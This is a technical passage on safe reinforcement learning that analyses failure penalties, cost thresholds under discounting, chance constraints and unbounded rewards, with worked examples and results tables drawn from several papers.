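In the last case, discounting reduces the 2% to 0.7%, which is below the 1% risk of a safe action. Thomas and colleagues left experiments with random outcomes to future work.

### The Minmax penalty

*ROSARL* avoids the problem with late failures by not discounting. It considers tasks that end when the agent reaches a terminal state, which may be a goal or a failure. A policy is safe, in the paper's sense, if it minimises the probability of ending in failure from every state. The paper's "Minmax penalty" is meant to be the smallest penalty that makes the best policy safe whatever the task. It depends on two properties of the world:

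- The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps before the task ends, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to end it.
- The controllability, written K here, measures how much the agent's choices affect safety. For each pair of different policies, find the state where their probabilities of ending safely differ most. K is the smallest of these differences over all pairs.

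The reward for entering a failure state should be below

min{r_min, (r_min − r_max)D/K}

This closely resembles the formula for F, with D in place of the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) and K in place of η.

The paper uses a four-state "chain-walk" as an illustration. The agent receives −1 on every step until the task ends. From the start, one action leads to a middle state with probability 1 − p and to the failure state with probability p, and the other action reverses these probabilities. From the middle state, each step reaches the goal with probability 1 − p and otherwise leaves the agent where it is.

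At p = 0, the agent can reach the goal in two steps or fail in one. If the penalty for failing is the usual 1, the agent gets a higher return by failing. Here D = 2 and K = 1, so the Minmax penalty is 2, equal to the total penalty for reaching the goal.

For p below 0.5, D is still 2 and K is 1 − 2p, so the Minmax penalty is 4 at p = 0.25 and 100 at p = 0.49. The formula gives a sufficient penalty, but a much smaller one also works. Going through the middle state takes 1 + 1/(1 − p) steps on average, so the agent prefers it to failure once the penalty is above 2.33 at p = 0.25, or 2.96 at p = 0.49. This contradicts half of the paper's main theorem, that any penalty smaller than the Minmax penalty leaves the best policy unsafe.

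A more serious problem with the definition of controllability is that K is 0, and the penalty infinite, if two different policies fail equally often from every state. Almost every world contains such a pair. For example, a robot in a deterministic maze may be able to reach the goal safely by going left or right around a wall. This maze has K = 0 by the paper's definition, although the paper says that a deterministic task has K = 1. Even in the chain-walk, the two actions in the middle state have the same effect, and the paper gets a positive K by counting only the "relevant" policies.

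A small change repairs the definition, which is to compare the safest policy only with policies that fail more often than it does from at least one state. For each of these policies, the largest difference in failure probability is found across all states, and K is the smallest of these values. Deterministic policies in a deterministic world either fail or don't, so K is 1, as intended.

### Estimating the penalty during training

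Calculating D and K would require knowing how every policy behaves, so the algorithm in *ROSARL* treats K as 1 and estimates the penalty as the agent learns. The agent records the lowest and highest state values it has estimated so far, V_min and V_max. When it enters a failure state, it replaces the reward with V_min − V_max or the lowest reward seen so far, whichever is lower.

The penalty can still grow when outcomes are random. Suppose V_max is 1, and the most dangerous state the agent visits leads to failure half the time and otherwise to an outcome worth 0. The penalty starts at 1, which lowers the value of that state to −0.5. The penalty rises to 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches 2. If failure from that state were certain, the penalty would rise by 1 each time without limit. The rule can therefore produce oversized penalties in tasks with irrecoverable states.

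A later paper, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), keeps this rule. It uses the difference between the highest and lowest estimated state values as the penalty and notes that this adds no settings to tune.

*ROSARL* first tests the rule in a small grid, where an agent must go around a wall to reach a goal without entering lava. Each step has a 25% chance of replacing the agent's chosen action with a random one. Among fixed penalties from 0 to 5, small ones led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning. The estimated penalty gave a good balance between safety and learning speed. With more randomness, the agent learned a larger penalty but still failed more often, because it starts next to the lava.

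The harder test uses a modified task from Safety Gym, a set of simulated-robot tasks. A robot must reach a series of goals without touching any hazard, and a collision ends the episode with a reward of −1. The paper adds its rule to TRPO, a standard learning algorithm, and compares this Minmax version with plain TRPO and two methods that limit collisions directly, including CPO. Over ten runs, the Minmax version failed far less often than the others, which learned to collect reward quickly but then often crashed. It also earned less reward, partly because the reward favours moving straight towards the goal. The main comparison doesn't include TRPO with a larger fixed penalty, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the estimation rule and how much from penalising collisions by more than 1.

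### Tolerating a small risk

A designer may accept some risk of failure, up to a limit. Massiani and colleagues show with a small example that a penalty can't reliably enforce that limit. The discount factor is 0.1 and the highest acceptable discounted failure probability is 0.01. An agent chooses once between staying where it is, for a return of 0, and leaving, for an immediate reward of 1 followed by failure one step later.

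If the agent leaves with probability θ, its discounted failure probability is 0.1θ. The best policy within the limit is therefore to leave with probability 0.1, for an expected reward of 0.1. With a penalty F, the agent instead maximises

θ(1 − 0.1F)

If F is below 10, the agent does best by always leaving, which carries ten times the acceptable risk. If F is above 10, it does best by never leaving, which gives up the reward it could earn within the risk limit. If F is exactly 10, every value of θ gives the same return, so the agent may leave always, never or some of the time.

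Changing the penalty can't fix this because the value is linear in θ, so its maximum is at one end unless the line is flat. The optimal policy under a risk limit often has to randomise, but an agent that maximises reward gains nothing by randomising unless its options are tied. The problem disappears when the acceptable risk is zero, because the designer then wants θ at one end.

One response is to make the limit a separate constraint with a cost threshold. Jiang, Mai and colleagues keep the penalty, but add the accumulated cost to the state and penalise only trajectories that exceed the limit. The agent can then consider how much of the limit it has used.

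### Agents that act randomly

With an entropy bonus, the optimal policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where the temperature λ is the size of the bonus. This probability is never zero, so with any finite penalty the agent will sometimes take an unsafe action.

*Viability of Future Actions* proves, for deterministic worlds with finitely many states, that a large enough penalty keeps the probability of each unsafe action below any chosen δ. A gap of λ ln(1/δ) between the Q-value of some safe action and that of the unsafe action is enough, where λ is the temperature. For a δ of one in a million, this gap is 1.38 at λ = 0.1 and 138 at λ = 10, so a designer who raises the temperature must also raise the penalty. The paper's experiments on a small grid with a cliff confirm that a high enough temperature overcomes any fixed penalty.

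The limit δ applies to every step, so small risks add up. A robot that acts fifty times a second takes 180,000 actions an hour. If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe action in an hour is about 16%.

After training, an engineer can remove a policy's randomness by always taking its most probable action. The paper proves that the resulting policy is perfectly safe once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold. This doesn't help during training, when the agent still needs random actions to explore.

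The entropy bonus can also make the final policy safer. An agent near a failure has fewer safe actions to choose from and earns a smaller bonus, so it learns to stay further away. In one experiment, a pendulum received more reward for leaning closer to 40 degrees, which was further than its motor could hold, and failed at 90 degrees. The agents trained without disturbances, and the tests added random forces of up to half the motor's maximum. The pendulum avoided failure in 16% of episodes at a temperature of λ = 0.1, 96% at λ = 0.2 and 100% at λ = 0.4. It also stood more upright at higher temperatures, which earned it less reward. Some one-legged hoppers trained at high temperatures stopped hopping and stood still.

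### Why not use a huge penalty?

With exact optimisation, raising the penalty above the threshold does no harm, and computing the values takes little extra work. Value iteration needs 1,375 updates to reduce an error of 100,000 to 0.1, about twice as many as when the error starts at 100. Agents that learn from samples with neural networks handle large penalties much worse.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) compares penalties of 1 and 1,000 for every step outside a safe region. In the first task, a vehicle must follow a path that swings 2.5 metres to each side, but the vehicle must stay within 1.8 metres of the centre of its lane. In the second, a quadrotor must fly a vertical loop whose top is half a metre above a ceiling. The reward therefore encourages the agent to leave the safe region in both tasks.

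The comparison also includes CPO and the paper's own method. The latter first learns a backup policy for returning to a small region known to be safe, then replaces any action that would make this return impossible with the closest action that keeps it possible. The table gives results from ten training runs per method, each tested on 1,000 episodes. Errors are distances from the target path, measured sideways for the vehicle and in all directions for the quadrotor.

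| Method | Vehicle: safe episodes | Vehicle: error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Quadrotor: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Penalty of 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Backup policy | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

In the vehicle task, a penalty of 1 is too small to keep even a perfect optimiser in the lane. When the path is furthest outside the lane, a vehicle at the lane's edge is 0.7 metres from the path and loses about 7.6 per step, so it does better by leaving the lane and incurring the penalty of 1. A penalty of 1,000 is more than a hundred times that loss.

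The large penalty made the vehicle safe but doubled its error. The backup method was just as safe with half the error, and its speed and heading were more accurate too, so safety itself doesn't explain the larger error. A perfect optimiser with the large penalty could have chosen the same behaviour as the backup method, so the agent's failure to find it is a failure of learning. However, the backup method has the advantage of a known model of the robot's dynamics, which the penalty doesn't require. Among the methods in the table that don't use such a model, the large penalty was by far the safest.

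Learning from penalties is difficult partly because rare failures make the estimates noisy. Suppose a policy fails immediately with probability 0.001 and the penalty is 100,000. The expected penalty per run is 100, but its standard deviation is about 3,160. A sample of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of containing no failures, which would make the policy look perfectly safe. If the sample contains two failures, the estimated penalty is 200 per run, twice the true value.

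Neural networks that estimate values add a second problem. They usually learn by reducing squared errors, so an error of 1,000 counts a million times as much as an error of 1. Fitting the penalties can then take priority over learning which safe behaviour earns slightly more.

The penalty can also affect the estimated values of safe states. At the edge of the viability kernel, the true value drops sharply from safe states to irrecoverable ones, and a larger penalty makes the drop larger. A network tends to smooth out this drop, which makes nearby safe states look dangerous. Massiani and colleagues point out that their proof requires values inside and outside the kernel to be independent, which they no longer are when a network approximates both. They write that it is an open question whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety in that case.

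An agent that learns to avoid the whole area near a failure collects little data there, so it may never correct the mistake. Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties may lead to poor exploration, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. Designers seldom know how large that penalty is, so one option is to start with a small one and raise it during training only as far as necessary, as augmented Lagrangian methods do in classical optimisation.

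## How should a limit on total cost be set, and what does it promise?

A designer who knows how much harm is acceptable can state that amount as a limit instead of searching for a penalty that produces it. The meaning of the limit depends on the range of costs, the discount factor and the length of an episode. Unless stated otherwise, the examples use γ = 0.99 and costs between 0 and 1.

### The constrained decision process

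A constrained Markov decision process has a cost c on every step as well as a reward. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward among those that satisfy

J = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

where d is the cost threshold. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list this among the most popular ways to express safety. Part of its appeal is that expected cost has the same mathematical form as value, so an algorithm can combine the two with a weight. Lagrangian methods do this, and adjust the weight during training until the policy meets the limit.

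The bounds on the return also apply to total cost, so J lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ) = 100. A threshold of 100 or more therefore excludes no policy. The threshold must also be at least the lowest cost that any policy can achieve, or no policy will satisfy it.

The range is much narrower if the agent incurs a single cost of 1 when it fails. J is then the discounted failure probability from the previous section. It can't exceed 1, so a threshold of 1 rules out no policies.

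### Converting a violation rate into a threshold

Suppose the cost is 1 on every step that breaks a safety rule and 0 on every other step, and the designer tolerates violations on a fraction ρ of steps. If the probability of a violation is ρ on every step, then

J = ρ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ρ/(1 − γ)

For an episode of T steps, the sum stops early and the threshold becomes ρ(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ).

*Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) allows dangerous actions on 10% of steps in two Safety Gym tasks and sets the threshold at 10, the value the formula gives for γ = 0.99. The correction for episode length is negligible at 1,000 steps, but at 100 steps it lowers the threshold to 6.3. A threshold of 10 would then allow dangerous actions on almost 16% of steps.

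Benchmarks often state their limits per episode, without discounting. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) cites a limit of 25 for Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, this allows violations on 2.5% of them, which corresponds to a discounted threshold of 2.5 at a discount factor of 0.99. Using 25 as the discounted threshold would allow 250 violations per episode.

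The conversion assumes that violations are spread evenly over the episode. The discounted cost of the 25 violations is 22.2 if they all come at the start and about 0.001 if they all come at the end. A policy could stay safe for 367 steps, break the rule on every one of the remaining 633, and still satisfy a discounted threshold of 2.5.

### Late failures

The same problem affects failures that happen only once. The policy from the previous section that is certain to fail at step 500 has a discounted failure cost of 0.0066, so it satisfies a threshold of 0.01, while a policy with a 2% chance of failing immediately does not.

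At this threshold, the limit allows a policy that is certain to fail, as long as the failure comes at step 459 or later. For a robot that acts fifty times a second, that is just over nine seconds after the start. At γ = 0.999 the limit still allows certain failure after about a minute and a half, and at γ = 0.9999 after about 15 minutes.

A designer can correct for this by choosing a stricter threshold. Any failure at or before step T adds at least γ^T to the discounted cost, so J is at least γ^T times the probability of failing by then. To keep that probability at or below δ, it is enough to set

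d = γ^T δ

For T = 500 and δ = 0.01, this gives a threshold of 0.000066, which is far stricter about early failures than necessary because it allows an immediate failure only 0.0066% of the time. Giving the cost its own discount factor of 0.9999 raises the threshold to 0.0095 and treats early and late failures almost equally, but it also loosens the bounds on how much each policy update can change the cost.

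Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) overlook the need for this correction in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*. They train a policy for treating sepsis on hospital records, and use a limit on discounted cost to keep it close to situations the records cover. In an appendix, they argue that for a suitable horizon H and γ close enough to 1, if the discounted cost is at most β, then the probability of leaving those situations within H steps is below β.

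A policy that leaves the covered situations only at step H is a counterexample. Its discounted cost is γ^H times the probability that it leaves. With β = 0.05, H = 20 and γ = 0.99, that probability can be as high as 6.1% while the discounted cost stays within the threshold β. The proof relies on costs after step H to make up for the discounting, but this policy incurs none. Lowering the threshold to γ^H β would fix the proof.

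### What a discounted limit means as a probability

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) shows that a limit on discounted total cost is equivalent to a time-weighted chance constraint, which limits an average of the failure probabilities over different periods.

Let τ be the step on which the agent first fails, with γ^τ = 0 if it never does. The agent pays a cost of 1 at step τ and nothing otherwise, so J = E[γ^τ]. Now give each period ending at step h a weight of (1 − γ)γ^h. These weights add up to 1, and the weighted average of the failure probabilities is

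(1 − γ)[P(τ ≤ 0) + γP(τ ≤ 1) + γ²P(τ ≤ 2) + …]

A failure at step τ counts in every period that ends at step τ or later. Together, those periods have a weight of

(1 − γ)(γ^τ + γ^(τ+1) + …) = γ^τ

Averaging over trajectories gives E[γ^τ], which is J. So J is at most δ exactly when the weighted average probability of staying safe is at least 1 − δ. (The main text of the paper ends each period one step earlier, which would give γJ, but the proof in its appendix includes the last step.)

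If we treat γ as the chance that the process continues after each step, J is the probability that the agent fails before the process stops. Only 0.66% of runs reach step 500. A threshold of 0.01 therefore limits the risk of failure over a short random period, but gives little assurance about a robot that has to work all day.

Wagener and colleagues use this limit in an algorithm that relies on a backup policy. During training, the backup takes over whenever a proposed action would raise the estimated failure cost by more than η compared with what the backup would do. The agent also learns to avoid triggering the backup, so that it can eventually act alone. Its failure cost is then at most

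(estimated cost of the backup) + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε

where σ allows for errors in the cost estimates and ε for imperfect training. At γ = 0.99, this bound is vacuous once σ + η reaches 0.01, because the second term is then 1. Adding no more than 0.01 to the failure cost requires σ + η to be at most 0.0001.

In tests on a point-shaped robot and a simulated cheetah, the method led to far fewer violations during training than CPO and other constrained methods. With one simple rule for calling the backup, the cheetah never violated its constraint in training but was consistently unsafe without the backup. Wagener and colleagues suggest that the rule blocked every action in some states, so the agent had no safe choice to learn.

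### Keeping a whole episode safe

Many designers want a simpler promise, that with probability at least 1 − δ the agent will complete an episode without any violation. This is called a joint chance constraint. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) shows how closely a limit on discounted cost can approximate it.

For an episode of N steps, they assign a cost of 1 − δ/N to each unsafe state and −δ/N to each safe one, and require the expected discounted total to be at most zero. Moving the constant δ/N to the other side turns this into a limit on the expected discounted number of unsafe steps:

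E[discounted number of unsafe steps] ≤ (δ/N)(1 − γ^N)/(1 − γ)

The right-hand side is the rate conversion from above, with a tolerated rate of δ/N.

The probability of at least one unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. Since every step has a weight of at least γ^(N−1), that expected number is at most the discounted number divided by γ^(N−1). Therefore

P(any violation) ≤ δκ, where κ = (1 − γ^N)/(N(1 − γ)γ^(N−1))

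The guarantee misses its target by at most δ(κ − 1). For a fixed N, this error shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, and it is zero without discounting. Dividing the tolerated rate by κ removes the error at any γ and changes the threshold to δγ^(N−1), which corrects for late failures in the same way as before.

The table gives the results for an episode of 500 steps and a tolerated failure probability of 0.1.

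| γ | Original threshold | Bound on failure probability | Tightened threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 2.99 | 0.00066 |
| 0.999 | 0.079 | 0.130 | 0.061 |
| 0.9999 | 0.098 | 0.103 | 0.095 |

The first row matches the settings in the paper's experiments with a humanoid robot, which acted fifty times a second in ten-second episodes. A bound of 2.99 on a probability is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. For the paper's other robot, a small drone with 1,000-step episodes and a target of 0.05, the bound is about 115.

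The algorithm first computes an update with PPO, a widely used learning method. If the update fails a test based on the estimated cost and its gradient, the algorithm replaces it with the closest one that passes. A second theorem bounds how far the policy can exceed its cost limit during training. The theorem assumes that the estimates from each run are bounded, so that Hoeffding's inequality applies. It also requires more runs than the experiments used. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed.

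In simulation, the humanoid learned to walk, squat and crawl under safety constraints, such as keeping its base at least 0.4 metres above the ground when squatting. In walking, the new method had substantially fewer violations than plain PPO and a similar final reward. Unlike plain PPO, it also respected the height limits in squatting and crawling. In squatting, it was safer than CPO and earned more reward. It was also safer there than a Lagrangian version of PPO, with very similar performance. PPO with a well-chosen penalty did about as well as the new method, but the right penalty depended heavily on the task.

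The drone had to fly to a changing target while avoiding obstacles, some of which moved towards it. Plain PPO with safety penalties gave up safety for a higher return, and larger penalties made training unstable. The new method kept violations low with a comparable return. The trained policies ran on a real humanoid and a real drone without further training, and the drone avoided approaching obstacles.

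The results may be so much better than the bound partly because the program estimates the cost from windows of 24 or 32 steps, taken from all parts of an episode, and restarts the discounting in each window. A late violation therefore counts about as much as an early one, which makes the limit closer to a limit on undiscounted cost.

Counting every unsafe step can also make the limit too strict. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of entering an unsafe area, and then stays there for 100 steps. Its failure probability is 0.01, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 1. Counting only the first violation avoids this problem. Without discounting, the expected cost then equals the failure probability. Mestres and colleagues also tried constraining the failure probability directly, but this tended to stall learning, possibly because the agent received too little feedback.

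### Should the threshold be zero?

Wagner and colleagues argue that when any violation would be a catastrophe, the threshold should be zero, because no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable. They think a designer who sets a positive threshold is confusing the goal with a setting that helps an algorithm learn.

A zero threshold also removes the problem with late failures. Costs are never negative, so their discounted sum can average zero only if the probability of ever incurring a cost is zero. This holds for any γ above 0 and any episode length.

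Learning a useful policy under such a limit is difficult. When CPO can't find a policy close to its current one that meets the limit, it ignores reward and reduces cost as fast as possible. Wagner and colleagues give a small example in which this leads to a safe policy with a needlessly low reward. One action leads to a reward through a state where the agent might make a costly mistake, and CPO learns to avoid that state instead of learning to act safely in it.

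The SB-TRPO algorithm requires each update to achieve only a fraction of the largest possible cost reduction (75% in the main experiments) and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. With finitely many states and actions, an idealised version converges to the lowest possible cost and the highest reward available at that cost.

The experiments used Safety Gymnasium tasks and set the cost limit to zero for every method that needs one. The table gives the share of episodes without violations and the average reward for two of the tasks. In Car Circle, a car earns reward for driving in a circle, and in Point Goal, a robot must reach goals among hazards.

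| Method | Car Circle: safe episodes | Car Circle: reward | Point Goal: safe episodes | Point Goal: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 99% | 7.5 | 68% | 2.4 |
| CPO | 99% | 0.96 | 86% | −1.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 86% | 8.7 | 47% | 2.8 |

SB-TRPO combined safety with a useful level of reward better than the other two methods, but its policies still broke the rules in about a third of Point Goal episodes. A cost threshold of zero is a target for training and doesn't guarantee that the trained policy will meet it. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when the policy is in use.

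They also gave the other methods a limit of 15. On the easier tasks, these methods became much less safe without earning much more reward. On the harder tasks, reward rose modestly and safety clearly fell. This supports their warning that agents will use whatever cost the limit allows, even when they gain little from it.

The main objection to a zero threshold is that some tasks can't be done at zero risk. Ma and colleagues give the example of emergency braking. A car that can slow down by at most 5 metres per second each second needs 40 metres to stop from a speed of 20 metres per second. If it starts braking 30 metres from an obstacle, every policy leads to a collision, so none satisfies a zero threshold. Random disturbances can have the same effect. Yan and colleagues note that strict avoidance is often impractical when the next state could be almost anything.

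Random actions are another obstacle. SB-TRPO's policies draw actions from a normal distribution, so the agent occasionally makes an extreme movement, even where a safer policy exists.

When zero cost is impossible, the idealised SB-TRPO still minimises the cost, but it gives up any amount of reward for even a tiny reduction in risk. If a delivery robot has a small chance of falling whenever it moves, it will learn to stay where it is. Zero is a sensible limit when the agent can avoid failure and still do its job. Otherwise, the designer has to choose an acceptable probability of failure and the period it covers, then calculate the limit from them.

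### Limits on averages, trajectories and starting states

A limit on expected cost still allows occasional disasters. Wachi and colleagues describe stricter alternatives, including limits on the total cost of every trajectory and on the cost of every step.

To enforce a limit on every trajectory, the agent can keep track of how much of its allowance is left. If the allowance starts at d, and the agent pays a cost c on some step, then

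next allowance = (current allowance − c)/γ

The trajectory stays within its limit exactly when the cost of each step is no more than the current allowance. Dividing by γ makes an unused allowance grow, because later costs count for less. An allowance of 0.01 grows to 1 after 459 steps, which is enough to allow a complete failure. So if the designer uses discounted costs and a threshold of 0.01, even a limit on every trajectory permits a policy that is certain to fail at step 459. A limit below 1 on the cost of each step would forbid the failure at any step.

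Wachi and colleagues point out that stricter limits usually reduce reward, and they recommend choosing the type of limit based on the level of safety the task requires.

Ma and colleagues apply the limit separately to every starting state from which some policy can satisfy it. A limit on the cost averaged over starting states may allow an agent that is safe from most of them but dangerous from a few. Their algorithm, Feasible Actor-Critic, trains a network that gives each state its own weight on the cost. The weight keeps growing for states from which no policy can meet the limit, so a very large weight suggests that a state is one of these.

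The table gives the results for the two Safety Gym tasks with a 10% limit on dangerous actions. "Over the limit" means that more than 10% of the actions in an episode were dangerous, so an episode within the limit may still contain dangerous actions.

| Method | Point-Button: dangerous actions | Point-Button: episodes over the limit | Car-Goal: dangerous actions | Car-Goal: episodes over the limit |
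|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible Actor-Critic | 6.4% | 3 of 100 | 6.1% | 8 of 100 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 10.5% | 52 of 100 | 12.3% | 69 of 100 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 11.1% | 66 of 100 | 9.8% | 47 of 100 |
| CPO | 13.2% | 73 of 100 | 16.7% | 77 of 100 |

In Car-Goal, PPO-Lagrangian met the average limit, yet almost half of its test episodes exceeded 10%. Feasible Actor-Critic had far fewer such episodes, but its average rate of dangerous actions was also much lower, and it earned the lowest reward in both tasks. The experiments don't include a standard method with a stricter average limit, such as 6%, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from treating each state separately.

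A limit for each starting state is still a limit on an average over runs. If a robot always starts from the same position, this limit is identical to the ordinary one, and some runs from that position can still have a far higher total cost than others.

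## Where do real rewards break the assumption?

The penalties, cost thresholds and confidence intervals in the previous sections all depend on knowing r_min and r_max. Some tasks have no such limits. In others the limits exist, but the designer has to guess them, or they are so far apart that the resulting bounds are too loose to be useful. The examples use γ = 0.99 unless stated otherwise.

### Rewards that grow with the state

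Control engineers often use the square of a system's distance from its target as the cost, which is unbounded if the distance is unbounded. A company's profit grows with its sales, and the cost of a queue grows with its length. Economists often measure well-being by the logarithm of consumption, which falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* uses this measure in a model of economic growth.

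The discounted return can be finite even when the reward keeps growing. If the reward starts at 1 and grows by a factor of g on every step, the discounted reward at step t is (γg)^t. The return is then 1/(1 − γg), as long as γg is below 1.

| Growth per step | Return at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 |
| 0.5% | 198 |
| 0.9% | 917 |
| 1% | 10,000 |
| 1.0102% (just above 1/γ) or more | Infinite |

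The discounted return stays finite when rewards grow more slowly than exponentially. For example, if a robot drifts one metre further from its target on every step and its cost at each step is the squared distance, its total discounted cost is about 1.97 million with a discount factor of 0.99.

The values are still unbounded if the starting reward can be any size. With growth of 0.5%, a reward that starts at x has a return of 198x.

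If rewards grow faster than discounting shrinks them, there may be no best policy. *Unbounded Markov Dynamic Programming with Weighted Supremum Norm Perov Contractions* (Toda, 2023) proves this kind of result for a person deciding when to spend their savings. Suppose savings grow by 20% a year, γ is 0.95, and spending an amount c has a utility of 2√c. Each year of waiting multiplies the discounted utility of spending everything by 0.95 × √1.2, or about 1.04. It is therefore always better to wait another year before spending everything, but a person who never spends gets no utility.

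A fixed failure penalty can also be too small to deter failure when rewards have no lower bound. Suppose a robot is stuck behind a locked door, x metres from its goal, and receives a reward of −x² on every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting forever has a value of −100x². If falling gives a single reward of −10,000 and nothing afterwards, falling at once has a higher return than waiting whenever x is above 10. In a building where the robot can never be more than 50 metres from its goal, any penalty above 250,000 prevents this.

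Some methods need rewards to be limited on only one side. In *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique*, Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2026) assume that rewards have an upper limit but not necessarily a lower one. They argue that in tasks with a goal, unlimited rewards away from it would encourage unrelated behaviour. An upper limit alone isn't enough to decide how large a failure penalty should be, because for the robot behind the door, the value of staying safe has no lower limit.

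### Unbounded noise around a bounded average

With the noisy speed sensor from the first section, values are still bounded, but individual returns are not. Suppose the sensor's errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A robot that walks perfectly still has a value of 100, but the variance of its return is 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²), or 50.3, so the standard deviation is 7.1. Half of the robot's returns are above the supposed maximum of 100.

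The penalty calculations still hold, because they depend only on average rewards. Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to the returns.

But testing is not necessarily harder without a known range, because knowing how quickly extreme values become rare can reduce the number of runs needed by more than knowing the range does. If the engineer knows that returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 7.1, about 193 runs are enough to estimate the value to within 1 at 95% confidence. An engineer who knows only that returns lie between 0 and 100, and so uses Hoeffding's inequality, needs about 18,400 runs for the same accuracy and confidence.

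A learned simulator can add this kind of noise to a task that had none. In SMBPO, the algorithm that Thomas and colleagues built around their failure penalty, each model predicts a normal distribution over the next state and reward. A reward drawn from that distribution can lie outside the task's actual range.

### Terms added by the algorithm

The designer may choose a bounded reward and then use an algorithm that adds something unbounded to it. One example is the penalty on each token in language-model training, which is often proportional to the logarithm of

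(token's probability under the model)/(its probability under a reference model)

The reference probability can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the penalty has no upper limit. If the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a token and the reference model assigns it one in a billion, the logarithm of the ratio is about 20. At a weight of 0.05, the penalty for this one token is about 1, which cancels the largest possible reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

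The entropy bonus can also break the assumption when actions are continuous. If a motor's setting follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, its entropy is 1.42 + ln σ, which is −5.5 at σ = 0.001 and falls without limit as σ shrinks. A policy that requires very precise movements can therefore lose reward on every step. SMBPO includes this bonus when it trains its value network, but calculates the failure penalty from the task rewards alone. A precise, safe policy could then have a value below r_min/(1 − γ), which the penalty lemma assumes is impossible.

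Novelty bonuses reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, and only some of them are bounded. A bonus of 1/√n for the nth visit to a state never exceeds 1, but one equal to a network's squared prediction error has no fixed limit. The prediction-error bonus also changes as the network learns, so an old measurement of its range may no longer apply.

### Bounds guessed from data

SMBPO recalculates its penalty after each episode from the smallest and largest rewards so far. To see how this can fail, take the robot that can stand still for a reward of 0 or sprint along a ledge and fall after 11 steps. Suppose it has only received rewards between 0 and 1, so a penalty of 0.12 per step looks large enough. If each step on the ledge actually earns 5, sprinting has a return of

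5 × 10.47 − 0.12 × 89.5 = 41.6

which is much better than standing still.

With the correct maximum reward of 5, the formula requires a penalty above 0.585, and sprinting is no longer worthwhile. But the robot first receives a reward of 5 on a step that already makes a fall unavoidable, so it has to fall at least once to learn how large the penalty should have been.

An unexpectedly low reward on a safe path causes the same problem, because it makes safety worth less than the designer assumed. In the SMBPO experiments, the robots earned more by moving faster, so the largest reward observed so far could keep rising as they improved.

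*ROSARL* also tracks the lowest and highest rewards and estimated values seen so far. These start at 0 and can only move further from it, which makes the penalty sensitive to errors in the value network. If the network once estimates a value of 1,000 in a task where the true maximum is 1, the penalty stays at 1,000 or more for the rest of training.

*Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) instead updates its estimated limits with exponential moving averages, so the effect of an outlier fades. The effect of a real extreme also fades, so the estimated range may exclude rewards the agent has already received.

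### Bounds that are true but useless

Suppose ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a catastrophe gives a reward of −1,000,000 and ends the run. Returns then lie between −1,000,000 and 100. Under Hoeffding's inequality, estimating a policy's value to within 1 at 95% confidence requires about 1.8 trillion runs. A single robot would take about 800,000 years to complete them at 14 seconds per run.

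Most of that requirement comes from the method. The engineer can instead estimate the ordinary return and the probability of a catastrophe separately. If about three million runs contain no catastrophe, the engineer can be 95% confident that the probability of one is below one in a million, and so that the expected loss is at most 1. These runs would still take about 16 months, because a rare failure is hard to rule out.

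A discount factor close to 1, or a long episode, has a similar effect. For a task with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* gives the number of episodes needed to learn a policy within ε of the best as on the order of SAH³/ε² in the worst case, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 states, 4 actions and ε = 1, this is 400 million episodes for 100 steps and 400 billion for 1,000 steps. If the designer raises ε to 10 for the 1,000-step task, in proportion to the episode's length, it is 4 billion.

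Bounds can also be loose because they cover states the system never visits. Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost*, give the example of a warehouse whose stock can range from −500 (unfilled orders) to 500. With their prices, the daily cost can reach 4,500, and the discounted cost at γ = 0.75 can reach 18,000. The policy they study orders enough each day to bring the stock up to 2, and daily demand is at most 10. After an initial period, the stock stays between −8 and 2. The daily cost is then at most 66, and the discounted cost at most 264.

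### Value estimates outside the possible interval

Even when the reward is bounded and the designer knows the bounds, a neural network may estimate impossible values. These networks usually end in a linear layer, which can output any number, and they learn partly from their own estimates. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the true value of a state can't exceed 100. But if the network gives the next state a value of 150, the training target for the present state can be as high as 1 + 0.99 × 150 = 149.5. Because the agent chooses actions with high estimates, it tends to select actions whose values are overestimated.

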